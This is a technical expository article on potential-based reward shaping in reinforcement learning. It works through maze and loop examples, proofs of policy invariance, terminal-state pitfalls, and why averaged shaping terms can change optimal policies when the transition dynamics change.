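# Potential-based reward shaping and why equivalent rewards can diverge under new dynamics

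## Rewards, transition dynamics and optimal policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, and designers often adjust it to speed up learning. One adjustment, potential-based reward shaping, assigns a score to every situation the agent can be in and adds the (discounted) change in that score to each step's reward. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this addition never changes which behaviour is best, so someone who infers a reward from behaviour cannot tell whether it includes such an addition. If the addition was computed from how one environment works, it can favour the wrong behaviour in another.

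### A robot in a maze

The standard model of rewards, transition dynamics and optimal policies is the Markov decision process, and a small maze can show its parts. A robot at a junction can reach the exit by climbing a ramp or walking through a corridor. The ramp is slippery, so the robot reaches the exit four times in five and otherwise slides into a ditch, from which it takes one step to return to the junction. The corridor always works but takes one step more than a successful climb. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. Nothing else gives a reward.

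The junction, corridor, ditch and exit are *states*, written s. Climbing and walking round are *actions*, written a. The *transition dynamics* T give the probability T(s'|s,a) of each next state s', given the current state and action, so T(exit | junction, ramp) is 0.8. These probabilities are *Markov*, meaning that they depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The *reward* r is the 10 at the exit. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number below 1, here 0.9.

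A *policy* π is a rule giving the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a run through the maze, and the *return* of a run is its discounted total of rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A clean climb returns 10. The corridor returns 0.9 × 10 = 9. A slide followed by a scramble out of the ditch and a clean climb returns 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected return.

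Three functions help in finding one. The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under a given policy. The *Q-function* Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and follows the policy after that. With a star, V* and Q* refer to optimal behaviour, and they satisfy a pair of equations known as the Bellman equations:

Q*(s,a) = Σ T(s'|s,a) · ( r(s,a,s') + γV*(s') ), summing over next states s'

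V*(s) = the largest Q*(s,a) over the available actions

At the junction, the corridor has a Q-value of 9. The ramp earns 10 with probability 0.8 and returns the robot to the junction two steps later with probability 0.2, so its Q-value is 8 + 0.2 × 0.81 × V*(junction). If the ramp is the better choice, V*(junction) equals this Q-value, and solving for it gives about 9.55. This is higher than 9, so the optimal policy is to take the ramp.

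The *advantage* A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) measures how much worse an action is than the best action in that state, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. It is zero for the ramp and about −0.55 for the corridor. The optimal choice depends only on how the Q-values within a state compare, so adding 100 to both Q-values at the junction would not change the advantages or the optimal policy.

If it rains, the ramp fails half the time. This changes the dynamics from T to T' but leaves the states, actions and reward the same. The corridor is still worth 9, but the ramp drops to about 8.65, so the optimal policy now takes the corridor.

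### Three ways to write a reward

The equations above use a reward that may depend on the state, the action and the next state. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists this form and two narrower ones. A *state-only* reward r(s) could penalize the robot for every step it spends in the ditch. A *state-action* reward r(s,a) could penalize the battery power that climbing uses, whether or not the climb succeeds. A *transition-based* reward r(s,a,s') can give a positive value to a climb that ends at the exit and nothing to one that ends in the ditch. The first two forms are special cases of the third that ignore some of its arguments.

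Any transition-based reward turns into a state-action reward by averaging over next states:

r(s,a) = Σ T(s'|s,a) · r(s,a,s')

For the dry ramp this gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so the averaged reward gives the robot 8 for setting off up the ramp, wherever it ends up. Averaging leaves every Q-value in the dry maze unchanged, because the Bellman equation already multiplies by T and sums over next states. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that for a fixed decision process the transition-based form adds no generality.

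This equivalence holds only for fixed dynamics, because the averaging depends on them. The 8 includes the dry ramp's slip rate, and in the rain the correct average is 5. If the reward stays at 8, the robot collects 8 for every attempt on the wet ramp, including failed ones, after which it can try again. The ramp's value is then about 13.4, which is more than the exit itself is worth, so the robot keeps climbing when it should walk round. The original reward, 10 for arriving at the exit, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the probability of arrival.

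So the choice of reward form, which seems unimportant in one environment, matters when the reward is also used in another. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) make a related distinction in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They say the choice is usually a formality when modelling a task but a real assumption when inferring a reward from data, because a learner who considers only state-action rewards has in effect assumed that the true reward does not depend on where the agent ends up.

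### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning looks for a policy given a reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the behaviour of an agent assumed to pursue it. The learner usually has the whole decision process except the reward, plus demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions from an "expert". It then looks for the reward that best explains the demonstrations.

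The practical motive for learning rewards from demonstrations is that good rewards are hard to write by hand. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) observe that even inserting a peg into a hole from camera images needs a non-trivial reward function, and most real tasks need a far more complicated one. Demonstrations can be easier to obtain, since a car maker, for example, can learn from its customers' driving. Arora and Doshi describe an early success in which researchers inferred an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features of flight from recorded behaviour, then used reinforcement learning on the inferred reward to teach a remotely controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

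Many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with anything an expert might do. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and proposed heuristics for choosing among the rewards, such as preferring one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies.

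The reward is even harder to infer from a perfect expert, because its behavior reveals so little. In the dry maze, it climbs the ramp every time. An observer learns that the ramp is at least as good as the corridor, but no amount of watching shows whether the corridor is worse by half a point or by five. Real experts make mistakes. A human driver sometimes takes the slower road, and a model in which experts never err would give that trip a probability of zero.

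A single modification deals with both difficulties. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues developed a probabilistic model of the expert for navigation and driving data, which they described as inherently noisy and imperfect. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey extended the approach to settings where information arrives step by step in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. In a random environment, such as one with a slippery floor, the earlier model counts the randomness of the environment along with the randomness of the agent's choices. Gleave and Toyer show that this biases it towards risky shortcuts. The causal version counts only the randomness in the agent's choice of action, given what the agent knows at the time.

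The resulting *entropy-regularised expert* maximises the expected discounted sum of reward plus a bonus, λH, at each step. Here H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the entropy of the policy in the current state, which is larger the more evenly the policy spreads its choices, and λ sets how much that counts. The best policy under this objective is a softmax:

π(a|s) = exp( Q_soft(s,a)/λ ) / Σ exp( Q_soft(s,a')/λ ), summing over the available actions a'

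Q_soft is the Q-function for the new objective. It satisfies the Bellman equation with the largest Q-value in each state replaced by λ log Σ exp(Q_soft/λ), a smoothed version of the maximum. The optimal policy gives exponentially more probability to actions with higher Q_soft values, but every action has a nonzero probability.

With λ = 1, this expert climbs the dry ramp about 65% of the time and takes the corridor otherwise. With λ = 0.1, it climbs about 99.6% of the time. As λ approaches zero, the expert approaches always taking the best action, and as λ grows, the probability of each choice approaches 50%. The expert therefore usually takes the best action, and it makes a mistake more often when doing so loses little reward.

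Taking logarithms of the softmax formula shows that λ times the log of the odds between two actions equals the difference between their soft Q-values. At the junction, the odds are about 65 to 35 and the difference is about 0.63. An observer can therefore infer from action frequencies how much better one action is than another, whereas the perfect expert's choices showed only which was better. The observer still learns only the differences between Q-values within a state, not their overall level, and each Q-value combines the reward for the current step with the value of everything after it.

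A similar expert applies the same softmax to the ordinary Q-function. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) distinguishes this approach from the first and calls it Boltzmann exploration, while Skalse and colleagues call an expert of this kind Boltzmann-rational. In the dry maze with λ = 1, it would climb about 63% of the time, so the two models differ only slightly here. Neither model describes people accurately. Skalse and colleagues concede that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational, so exact results about what such experts reveal apply to idealised experts.

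### Why move a reward rather than a policy

In the dry maze, copying the expert's policy is enough to make the robot behave like the expert, without using a reward. In the rain, the copied policy of always climbing has an expected return of about 8.4, while a robot that uses the reward of 10 for reaching the exit and replans with the new dynamics takes the corridor and gets 9. Replanning is possible because a reward is meant to specify what is wanted, which an agent can pursue in any environment, whereas a policy specifies only what to do in one.

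Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the argument that even a slight change in the environment, such as a different level of noise in the transitions, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, and that there is no straightforward way to revise it. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell calling the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) also describe a policy as less portable than a reward, but they warn that a shaped reward may stop producing optimal behaviour when the dynamics change.

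Robert Lucas made a similar argument in economics in 1976. He argued that people's decision rules shift when the government changes its policies, so a model fitted to the old rules misleads policymakers who use it to predict the effects of a change. Cao and colleagues take this as the reason to look for the specific reward people face, rather than just any reward that reproduces their past behavior.

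*Reward transfer* means learning a reward in one environment and optimising it in another. It succeeds if the resulting policy scores well on the true reward. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of drivers who demonstrate driving on a closed test track, while the learned controller has to work on city streets. Skalse and colleagues point to robots that learn in a simulator whose physics differs slightly from reality. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention laboratories that can cheaply vary the mass or friction of the objects a robot handles, but need a skilled operator for every demonstration.

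Villin and colleagues also qualify the whole case by saying that a reward can transfer "in principle". Demonstrations under one set of dynamics only partly determine the reward, and what they leave undetermined may matter under other dynamics. In the maze, for example, one reward gives 10 for arriving at the exit by either route. Another gives 8 for setting off up the ramp and 10 for stepping out of the corridor into the exit. In dry weather the two produce identical Q-values, so the entropy-regularised expert behaves identically under both, and no number of dry-weather demonstrations could distinguish them. In the rain, the robot takes the corridor under the first reward and the ramp under the second.

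Two rewards that explain behaviour equally well under one set of dynamics may not have the same optimal policies under another. The 1999 theorem gives a large family of pairs that share optimal policies under any dynamics, in which the two rewards differ by a potential-based shaping term. Averaging that term over the old dynamics, as with the 8 on the ramp, produces pairs whose optimal policies can differ when the dynamics change.

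## The theorem: adding a potential difference leaves optimal policies unchanged

Many tasks give a reward only at the end, and an agent that begins by acting at random may take a very long time to reach it even once. An obvious remedy is to add a bonus for progress. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to their account, which is quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 theorem. It earned the bonus on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

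*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) recounts a similar case from the 1999 paper, in which a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of states. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so stepping forward and back gives a total of 1. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth for long enough collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

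Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that removes this loophole. The designer picks a *potential function* Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and adds to each step's reward the *shaping term*

F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

In Klassen's row, Φ could rise by 3 from each state to the next. A step forward still earns the extra 3, but a step back now loses another 3, so the two steps together have a total reward of −2, the same as with no bonus.

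The theorem is that the reward r + F has exactly the same optimal policies as r for any potential Φ. The potential can be a careful estimate of how promising each state is, or a list of random numbers. Online notes titled *Reward Shaping* trace a similar result to Porteus in 1975.

### Proof by cancellation

Take any run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up its discounted shaping terms:

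[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The agent gains γΦ(s₁) on arriving at s₁ and loses γΦ(s₁) on leaving it. The same happens at s₂ and at every later state, so after N steps only the two ends remain:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

As N grows, γᴺ shrinks towards zero and this telescoping sum approaches −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's expected return from s₀ by Φ(s₀), so it preserves the whole ranking of policies. A policy that is slightly worse than optimal under r is worse by the same amount under r + F.

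A numerical example with a loop of three states, A, B and C, shows the cancellation. At each step the agent either waits or moves to the next state, with C leading back to A. Waiting at A gives a reward of 1 per step, and every other action gives 0. With γ = 0.9, waiting at A forever has a discounted return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and circling forever has a return of 0. The potential Φ is 10 at A, 20 at B and 30 at C. For comparison, the last column shows a naive progress bonus, which rewards any rise in Φ but doesn't penalize a fall.

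| Step | Shaping term | Naive bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 | 10 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 30 − 20 = 7 | 10 |
| C to A | 0.9 × 10 − 30 = −21 | 0 |
| Wait at A | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 |

Over one lap from A, the discounted shaping terms sum to 8 + 0.9 × 7 − 0.81 × 21 = −2.71. Each lap counts 0.729 times as much as the one before, so the shaping terms for circling forever sum to −2.71 / 0.271 = −10. Those for waiting at A forever also sum to −10, since −1 / 0.1 = −10. Shaping therefore lowers the value of waiting from 10 to 0 and the value of circling from 0 to −10, so waiting is still better by 10. Under the naive bonus, circling is worth about 70 and waiting 10, so the agent circles.

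Individual steps around the loop earn positive shaping rewards, and a whole lap can too if the potential is negative. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects the common claim that a cycle generates no shaping reward. Shaping still gives the agent no advantage from looping over anything else it might do.

### Proof from the Bellman equation

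Another proof works on Q-values instead of whole runs. Klassen sets it out. Take the Bellman equation for Q*, write V*(s') as max Q*(s',a'), the value of the best next action a', and subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, inside the sum, add γΦ(s') and take it away again, with the subtraction inside the maximum:

Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = Σ T(s'|s,a) · ( r(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max [Q*(s',a') − Φ(s')] )

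The middle terms are the shaping term F. Writing Q'(s,a) for Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) gives

Q'(s,a) = Σ T(s'|s,a) · ( r(s,a,s') + F(s,s') + γ max Q'(s',a') )

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward. When γ < 1, it has only one bounded solution, so Q' is the optimal Q-function under r + F. The values of all actions in a state decrease by the same Φ(s), so the advantages don't change.

The argument also covers the entropy-regularised expert. Subtracting a constant from every Q_soft in a state lowers the smoothed maximum, λ log Σ exp(Q_soft/λ), by the same constant, just as it would lower the ordinary maximum. The expert therefore chooses each action with the same probability under r and r + F, so its demonstrations cannot reveal a shaping term.

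### Any dynamics will do

Neither proof relies on any property of the transition dynamics. The cancellation happens within each run, and T only determines how often each run occurs. In the Bellman proof, T only sets the weights in the sum, and the proof works with any other transition probabilities. A transition-based shaping term therefore doesn't change which policies are optimal under T, T' or any other dynamics.

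This holds even when the designer computed Φ from one particular environment. In the dry maze, V* is about 9.55 at the junction, 10 in the corridor and 8.59 in the ditch. The exit ends the run and has a potential of 0. If the designer uses these values as Φ, a successful climb earns 10 − 9.55 = 0.45, a slide into the ditch earns about −1.81, and stepping into the corridor earns −0.55. All other steps earn 0. In dry weather, the average reward for trying the ramp is 0.8 × 0.45 − 0.2 × 1.81, or zero, and the robot climbs.

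In the rain, with the same rewards, the ramp succeeds half the time and gives an average reward of −0.68. Adding the discounted value of what follows a slide brings the ramp's value to −0.90, compared with −0.55 for the corridor, so the robot correctly switches to the corridor. The difference of 0.35 is the same as under the original reward, where the values are 8.65 and 9. The potential still contains dry-weather information, but the robot receives Φ for the state it actually reaches. If the designer had replaced Φ(s') with its dry-weather average, the guarantee would not extend to the rain.

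Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any additive term that is not a potential difference changes the optimal policy for some combination of dynamics and original reward. A designer who knows nothing about the environment therefore can't safely add any other bonus, although multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also safe. Bahrpeyma warns against reading the converse as a ban on every other bonus. For example, a naive progress bonus does no harm on a track with no forks where the agent can only move forward, but its safety depends on the track.

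### What the cancellation requires

The shaping term and the agent's objective must use the same discount factor. If the term contains γ but the agent discounts by some other factor β, gains on arrival no longer match losses on departure, and the shaping terms add up to

−Φ(s₀) + (γ − β) · [ Φ(s₁) + βΦ(s₂) + β²Φ(s₃) + … ]

The part after −Φ(s₀) depends on every state the agent visits. It adds (γ − β)Φ(s') to the reward at each step, so a more impatient agent (β < γ) gains by staying where the potential is high, and a more patient one (β > γ) gains by avoiding those states. In the three-state loop, if the shaping terms still use γ = 0.9 but the agent discounts by β = 0.8, waiting at A is worth 5 in true reward and −5 in shaping, or 0 in total. Circling earns no true reward but about 0.33 in shaping, so the shaped reward favours circling over waiting.

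The extreme case is β = 1, which means no discounting. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) work it out in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* for a navigation task whose potential is minus the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays at its starting distance collects 0.01 per step. Over a full episode of 324 steps this adds up to 3.24, compared with about 0.1 in a successful episode of 20 steps. The discounted objective does not change, but the per-step rewards that the learning algorithm handles are skewed towards long episodes.

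The potential must also be bounded, or γᴺΦ(s_N) may not shrink to zero as N grows. Suppose the states are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on without end, γ = 0.9, and the potential starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1/0.9 from each state to the next. An agent that moves up one state at every step gets a shaping term of exactly 0 each time, while one that stays in state 0 gets −0.1 per step, for a discounted total of −1. Shaping alone therefore gives the moving agent an advantage of 1. This cannot happen with finitely many states, because the potential is then bounded. When γ = 1, γᴺ does not shrink, so the theorem requires an end state that every policy eventually reaches.

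The ends of episodes cause more trouble in practice. When an episode ends at s_N, the agent never leaves that state, so the state's potential is never subtracted from the return. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) derives the leftover term, γᴺΦ(s_N), and gives an example with two terminal states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If γ = 0.9 and the preceding state has a potential of 0, the shaped reward is 900 for entering the first state and 109 for entering the second. Shaping makes the agent prefer the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99.

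Grześ solves this by setting Φ to zero wherever a run ends. The last shaping term is then −Φ(s) for the state before the end, which cancels the potential left over from earlier terms. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final step, but that fails because the potential of the second-to-last state then remains in the total. The original theorem dealt with endless tasks and tasks with a single absorbing state, where a non-zero potential at the end does less harm. In Klassen's undiscounted row, the goal has a potential of 9, and every run that reaches it has the same 9 left in its total.

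Even a constant bonus can change the optimal policy if the potential isn't zero at terminal states. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1). With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 2 per step corresponds to a potential of −20 everywhere. This is harmless in a task that never ends. But suppose a robot can either stand still forever for no reward or take one step to an exit worth 10. With the bonus, leaving earns 12 and standing still earns a discounted total of 20, so the robot stays. Setting the potential at the exit to zero raises the bonus for leaving from 2 to 20. Leaving then earns 30, which restores the original gap of 10.

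A time limit creates the same leftover. If the three-state loop stops after ten steps, an agent that ends at C keeps 0.9¹⁰ × 30, about 10.5, while one that ends at A keeps 3.5. The best plan under the shaped reward is then to wait at A for eight steps and move to C just before the limit, which loses 0.8 of true reward but gains 7.0 from the leftover. Müller and Kudenko therefore require the potential to be zero at a time limit too. Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave the potential in place at their time limit and accept the error, since 0.99³²⁴ is only about 0.04. That is reasonable when episodes are long and γ makes the leftover small, but not for the loop.

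### Shaping as a starting guess

Shaping never changes which policies are optimal, but *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains what it does for a learner that uses *Q-learning*. This algorithm keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each step, it moves the entry for the current state and action part of the way towards the target, r + γ max Q(s',a'). The error is the difference between the target and the current entry.

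Wiewiora compared two such learners. One receives shaping rewards. The other does not, but each entry in its table starts out higher by Φ(s). Given the same experience, their errors are

with shaping: r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)

with a raised table: r + γ max [Q(s',a') + Φ(s')] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)]

These are equal, because Φ(s') does not depend on the next action and can come out of the maximum. Both tables change by the same amount, so they still differ by Φ after the update, and by induction after every later one. Most rules for choosing an action, including greedy, ε-greedy and softmax selection, depend only on differences between Q-values in the same state, so the two learners behave identically under any of them.

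For these learners, the potential is a first guess at the value of each state, which they gradually correct with experience. This makes the theorem less surprising, since a learner that converges from any starting Q-values will converge from these. It also shows how shaping can backfire. Wiewiora notes that a learner whose Q-values start too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal, whereas polynomial time is enough with optimistic starting values in a deterministic environment.

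Bahrpeyma limits the equivalence to tables of Q-values and closely related methods, and advises against assuming it holds for neural networks or for action rules that depend on the absolute level of the values. The policy-invariance theorem has no such restriction because it concerns the decision process, not the algorithm used to solve it.

### Learning speed and recent practice

Ng and colleagues suggested choosing a potential close to V*, because when Φ = V*, every state's optimal value under the shaped reward is zero and the learner has little to work out beyond the next step. In one of their experiments, described by Klassen, an agent crossed a grid in which each move went as intended 80% of the time and otherwise in a random direction. They roughly estimated how many moves the agent would need by dividing its distance from the goal, in moves, by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate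 as the potential. They also tried half that potential, and reported that potentials of this kind can cut learning time substantially.

Even a good potential does not always make learning fast. Müller and Kudenko gave a Q-learning agent the exact V* as its potential on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent converged quickly when its Q-values started at zero, but had not converged after 100,000 training steps when they all started at 1 or at −1. Adding a constant to Φ can correct such a mismatch between the potential and the initial Q-values without changing the optimal policy. This is useful with neural networks, whose initial Q-values are hard to set. With a bad potential, the delay has no upper limit. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) describes how shaping can steer exploration away from the productive parts of an environment even though the optimal policy stays the same.

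Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how shaping affects learning even when it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, using 160 training runs on small grid mazes with agents that saw only nearby cells. In a maze with a river of lava, a potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning, but one based on straight-line distance showed no clear benefit over no shaping. The straight-line potential also more than doubled lava deaths early in training. Lava ends the run, so its potential has to be zero. As a result, halfway to the goal, a step into the lava gave a reward of about 0.5, while the best step forward gave about 0.12. Dying was never optimal, because the shaping terms add up to the same total in every finished run, but agents early in training had not yet learned this. A naive progress bonus did even worse, and none of the 20 agents trained with it learned the task.

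Designers increasingly obtain potentials from other models. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) uses the cancellation argument to justify a shaping term for robots that handle objects. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) builds potentials with a model that interprets images and text, and refines them during training. A changing potential is safe if each step adds γΦ_new(s') − Φ_old(s), where Φ_old is the version in force when the agent leaves s and Φ_new is the version in force when it arrives at s'. The next step then subtracts Φ_new(s'), so the terms cancel. Many algorithms store old steps and reuse them for learning. Bahrpeyma notes that the terms no longer cancel if the software updates a stored step's arrival potential but not its departure potential.

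Rewards that language models write from scratch usually lack this structure. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards omit the discount correction and may include penalties for standing still, so they aren't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. Curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states, have the same problem. Forbes and colleagues convert these bonuses into a form that preserves the optimal policy, for example by subtracting the accumulated bonus at the end of each episode.

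*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested that repair, along with other methods that preserve the optimal policies, on Montezuma's Revenge, a hard exploration video game with very rare rewards. None of them outperformed the unmodified curiosity bonus. The paper's own method did, by adjusting the bonus only when it would change which action looks best according to the agent's current value estimates. The resulting bonus is not a potential difference, and it can preserve the optimal policies because it uses information about the environment. A potential difference needs no such information, so its guarantee survives a change of dynamics. A bonus corrected with value estimates from one environment would need correcting again in another.

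## Why the added term can change the best policy under new dynamics

A state-action reward cannot include the potential of the state the agent actually reaches, which is what keeps a shaping term harmless under any dynamics. A designer or learning algorithm that puts shaping into this form has to replace Φ(s') with an expected value, which comes from the training dynamics T. The result is the true reward plus an *averaged shaping term*:

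r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE_T[Φ(s')] − Φ(s)

E_T[Φ(s')] stands for Σ T(s'|s,a) · Φ(s'), the average potential of the next state. Under T, the averaged term leaves the optimal policies alone. Under new dynamics T', the correct average is E_T'[Φ(s')], but r̃ still contains the old one. Adding and subtracting the correct average gives

r̃(s,a) = [ r(s,a) + γE_T'[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) ] + δ(s,a)

δ(s,a) = γ( E_T[Φ(s')] − E_T'[Φ(s')] )

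The part in square brackets is a properly shaped reward for T', so it has the same optimal policies there as the true reward. Only the *residual* δ can change which policies are optimal. It is positive for an action that used to lead to higher potentials than it does now, which makes the action look better than it is, and negative in the opposite case. It is zero if the action's outcomes are unchanged, or if the change only moves probability between states with equal potentials.

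### A reversal in three states

An agent starts in state A, where left leads to B and right leads to C. Acting in B gives a reward of 1, acting in C gives 0, and both end the episode. With γ = 0.9, going left is worth 0.9 and going right is worth 0.

Let Φ(B) = 10, with a potential of zero everywhere else. The shaped state-action reward is 0.9 × 10 = 9 for left, 0 for right, 1 − 10 = −9 in B and 0 in C. Going left therefore returns 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9 and going right returns 0, the same as under the true reward.

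If the destinations are then swapped, so that left leads to C and right to B, the agent should go right. But the shaped reward still gives 9 for choosing left, and left no longer leads to B, where the agent receives the −9 that used to cancel most of that reward. Left now returns 9, and right returns 0.9 × (−9) = −8.1.

When the same shaping is defined on transitions, the agent gets the 9 for moving from A to B, whichever action it took. After the swap, right returns 9 − 8.1 = 0.9 and left returns 0, so the agent chooses right.

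| Reward | Left, training | Right, training | Left, swapped | Right, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Shaped, state-action | 0.9 | 0 | 9 | −8.1 |
| Shaped, transition-based | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The residual is +9 for left and −9 for right, and this gap of 18 turns right's true lead of 0.9 into a deficit of 17.1.

A potential much smaller than 10 would also reverse the choice. If Φ(B) = x, then after the swap left returns 0.9x and right returns 0.9(1 − x), so the reversal begins once x is above 0.5. Below that, the averaged term is still wrong for the new dynamics, but the error is too small to change the choice. The true value of B is 1, so the potential that Ng and colleagues recommended for fast learning, Φ = V*, is large enough to cause the reversal.

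### How much return the residual can cost

Under T', let J(π) be the expected true return of a policy π, and let D(π) be the expected discounted sum of the residuals it collects. The properly shaped part of r̃ returns J(π) − Φ(s₀), by the telescoping argument, so the whole of r̃ returns

J(π) − Φ(s₀) + D(π)

Let π* be the best policy for the true reward under T', and π̃ the best policy for r̃. Since π̃ does at least as well as π* on r̃, and Φ(s₀) is the same for both,

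J(π̃) + D(π̃) ≥ J(π*) + D(π*)

so the loss in true return, J(π*) − J(π̃), is at most D(π̃) − D(π*). Every residual lies between min δ and max δ, and the discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ). Therefore

loss ≤ (max δ − min δ) / (1 − γ)

A residual that is the same for every state and action doesn't change which policy is best in an endless task. If episodes can end, the steps after the end count as having δ = 0, so the maximum and minimum of δ must be taken over a set that includes zero.

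The bound can be very loose. In the swapped example it is 18/0.1 = 180, while the actual loss is 0.9. The gap arises because the bound covers the case where the residual is at its most extreme on every step forever, whereas this agent passes through A only once. Counting only that visit lowers the bound to 18, which is still more than the agent could lose.

How large δ can be depends on the change in dynamics and on the range of the potential. Write d(s,a) for the amount of probability that the change moves from some next states to others, which is ½ Σ |T'(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,a)|. Moving that much probability alters the average potential most if it all goes from the state with the highest potential to the state with the lowest, or the reverse. Hence

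|δ(s,a)| ≤ γ · d(s,a) · (max Φ − min Φ)

and, with d now the largest d(s,a) over all states and actions,

loss ≤ 2γd (max Φ − min Φ) / (1 − γ)

A small change in dynamics thus guarantees a small loss only if the potential has a small range. If Φ(B) is −10 instead of 10, the shaped rewards are −9 for left, 0 for right, 11 in B and 0 in C, and left is still worth 0.9 more than right in training. If the new dynamics then send the agent the wrong way one time in twenty, left is still clearly better, with a true value of 0.855 against 0.045 for right. But under the shaped reward, left is worth −9 + 0.95 × 9.9 = 0.405 and right is worth 0.05 × 9.9 = 0.495, so the agent goes right and loses 0.81 in true value.

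An agent that copied the old policy would have lost nothing here, so replanning on a badly shaped reward can be worse than having no reward at all. The limit for a single visit to A is 0.9 here, and the agent loses nearly all of it. With a more negative potential, the reversal begins at a lower slip rate, which is 1 in 22 at a potential of −10 and about 1 in 2,000 at −1,000.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related bound for entropy-regularised agents. They treat the problem geometrically. Each potential produces one averaged shaping term, which is a list with one number for every state-action pair, and all these lists together form a flat subspace. A change of dynamics tilts the subspace. If the learner fits the training expert perfectly, the loss under the new dynamics is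 at most

2D² sin²θ / η

where θ is the largest angle between the old and new subspaces, D is the largest distance between any two rewards that the learner considers, and η shrinks as the entropy bonus gets weaker. They also show that sin θ is at most a constant times the size of the change in dynamics.

Their bound therefore shrinks with the square of the change, while the δ bound shrinks only in proportion to it. This is because an entropy-regularised agent shifts its action probabilities gradually, and small shifts away from an optimum reduce its objective very little. An agent without the entropy bonus switches completely from one action to another once the residual exceeds the true gap between them.

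Both bounds need a cap, one on the range of Φ and the other on D. Without a cap, even the smallest change in the dynamics can alter the best policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for the standard models of an expert, no amount of data guarantees a reward with the right optimal policies if the new dynamics differ at all from the old ones.

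### When the learned reward is the old advantage

Learning algorithms can arrive at the potential Φ = V* without anyone intending it. With this potential, r(s,a) + γE_T[V*(s')] equals Q*(s,a), so the shaped reward is Q*(s,a) − V*(s), the advantage under the training dynamics.

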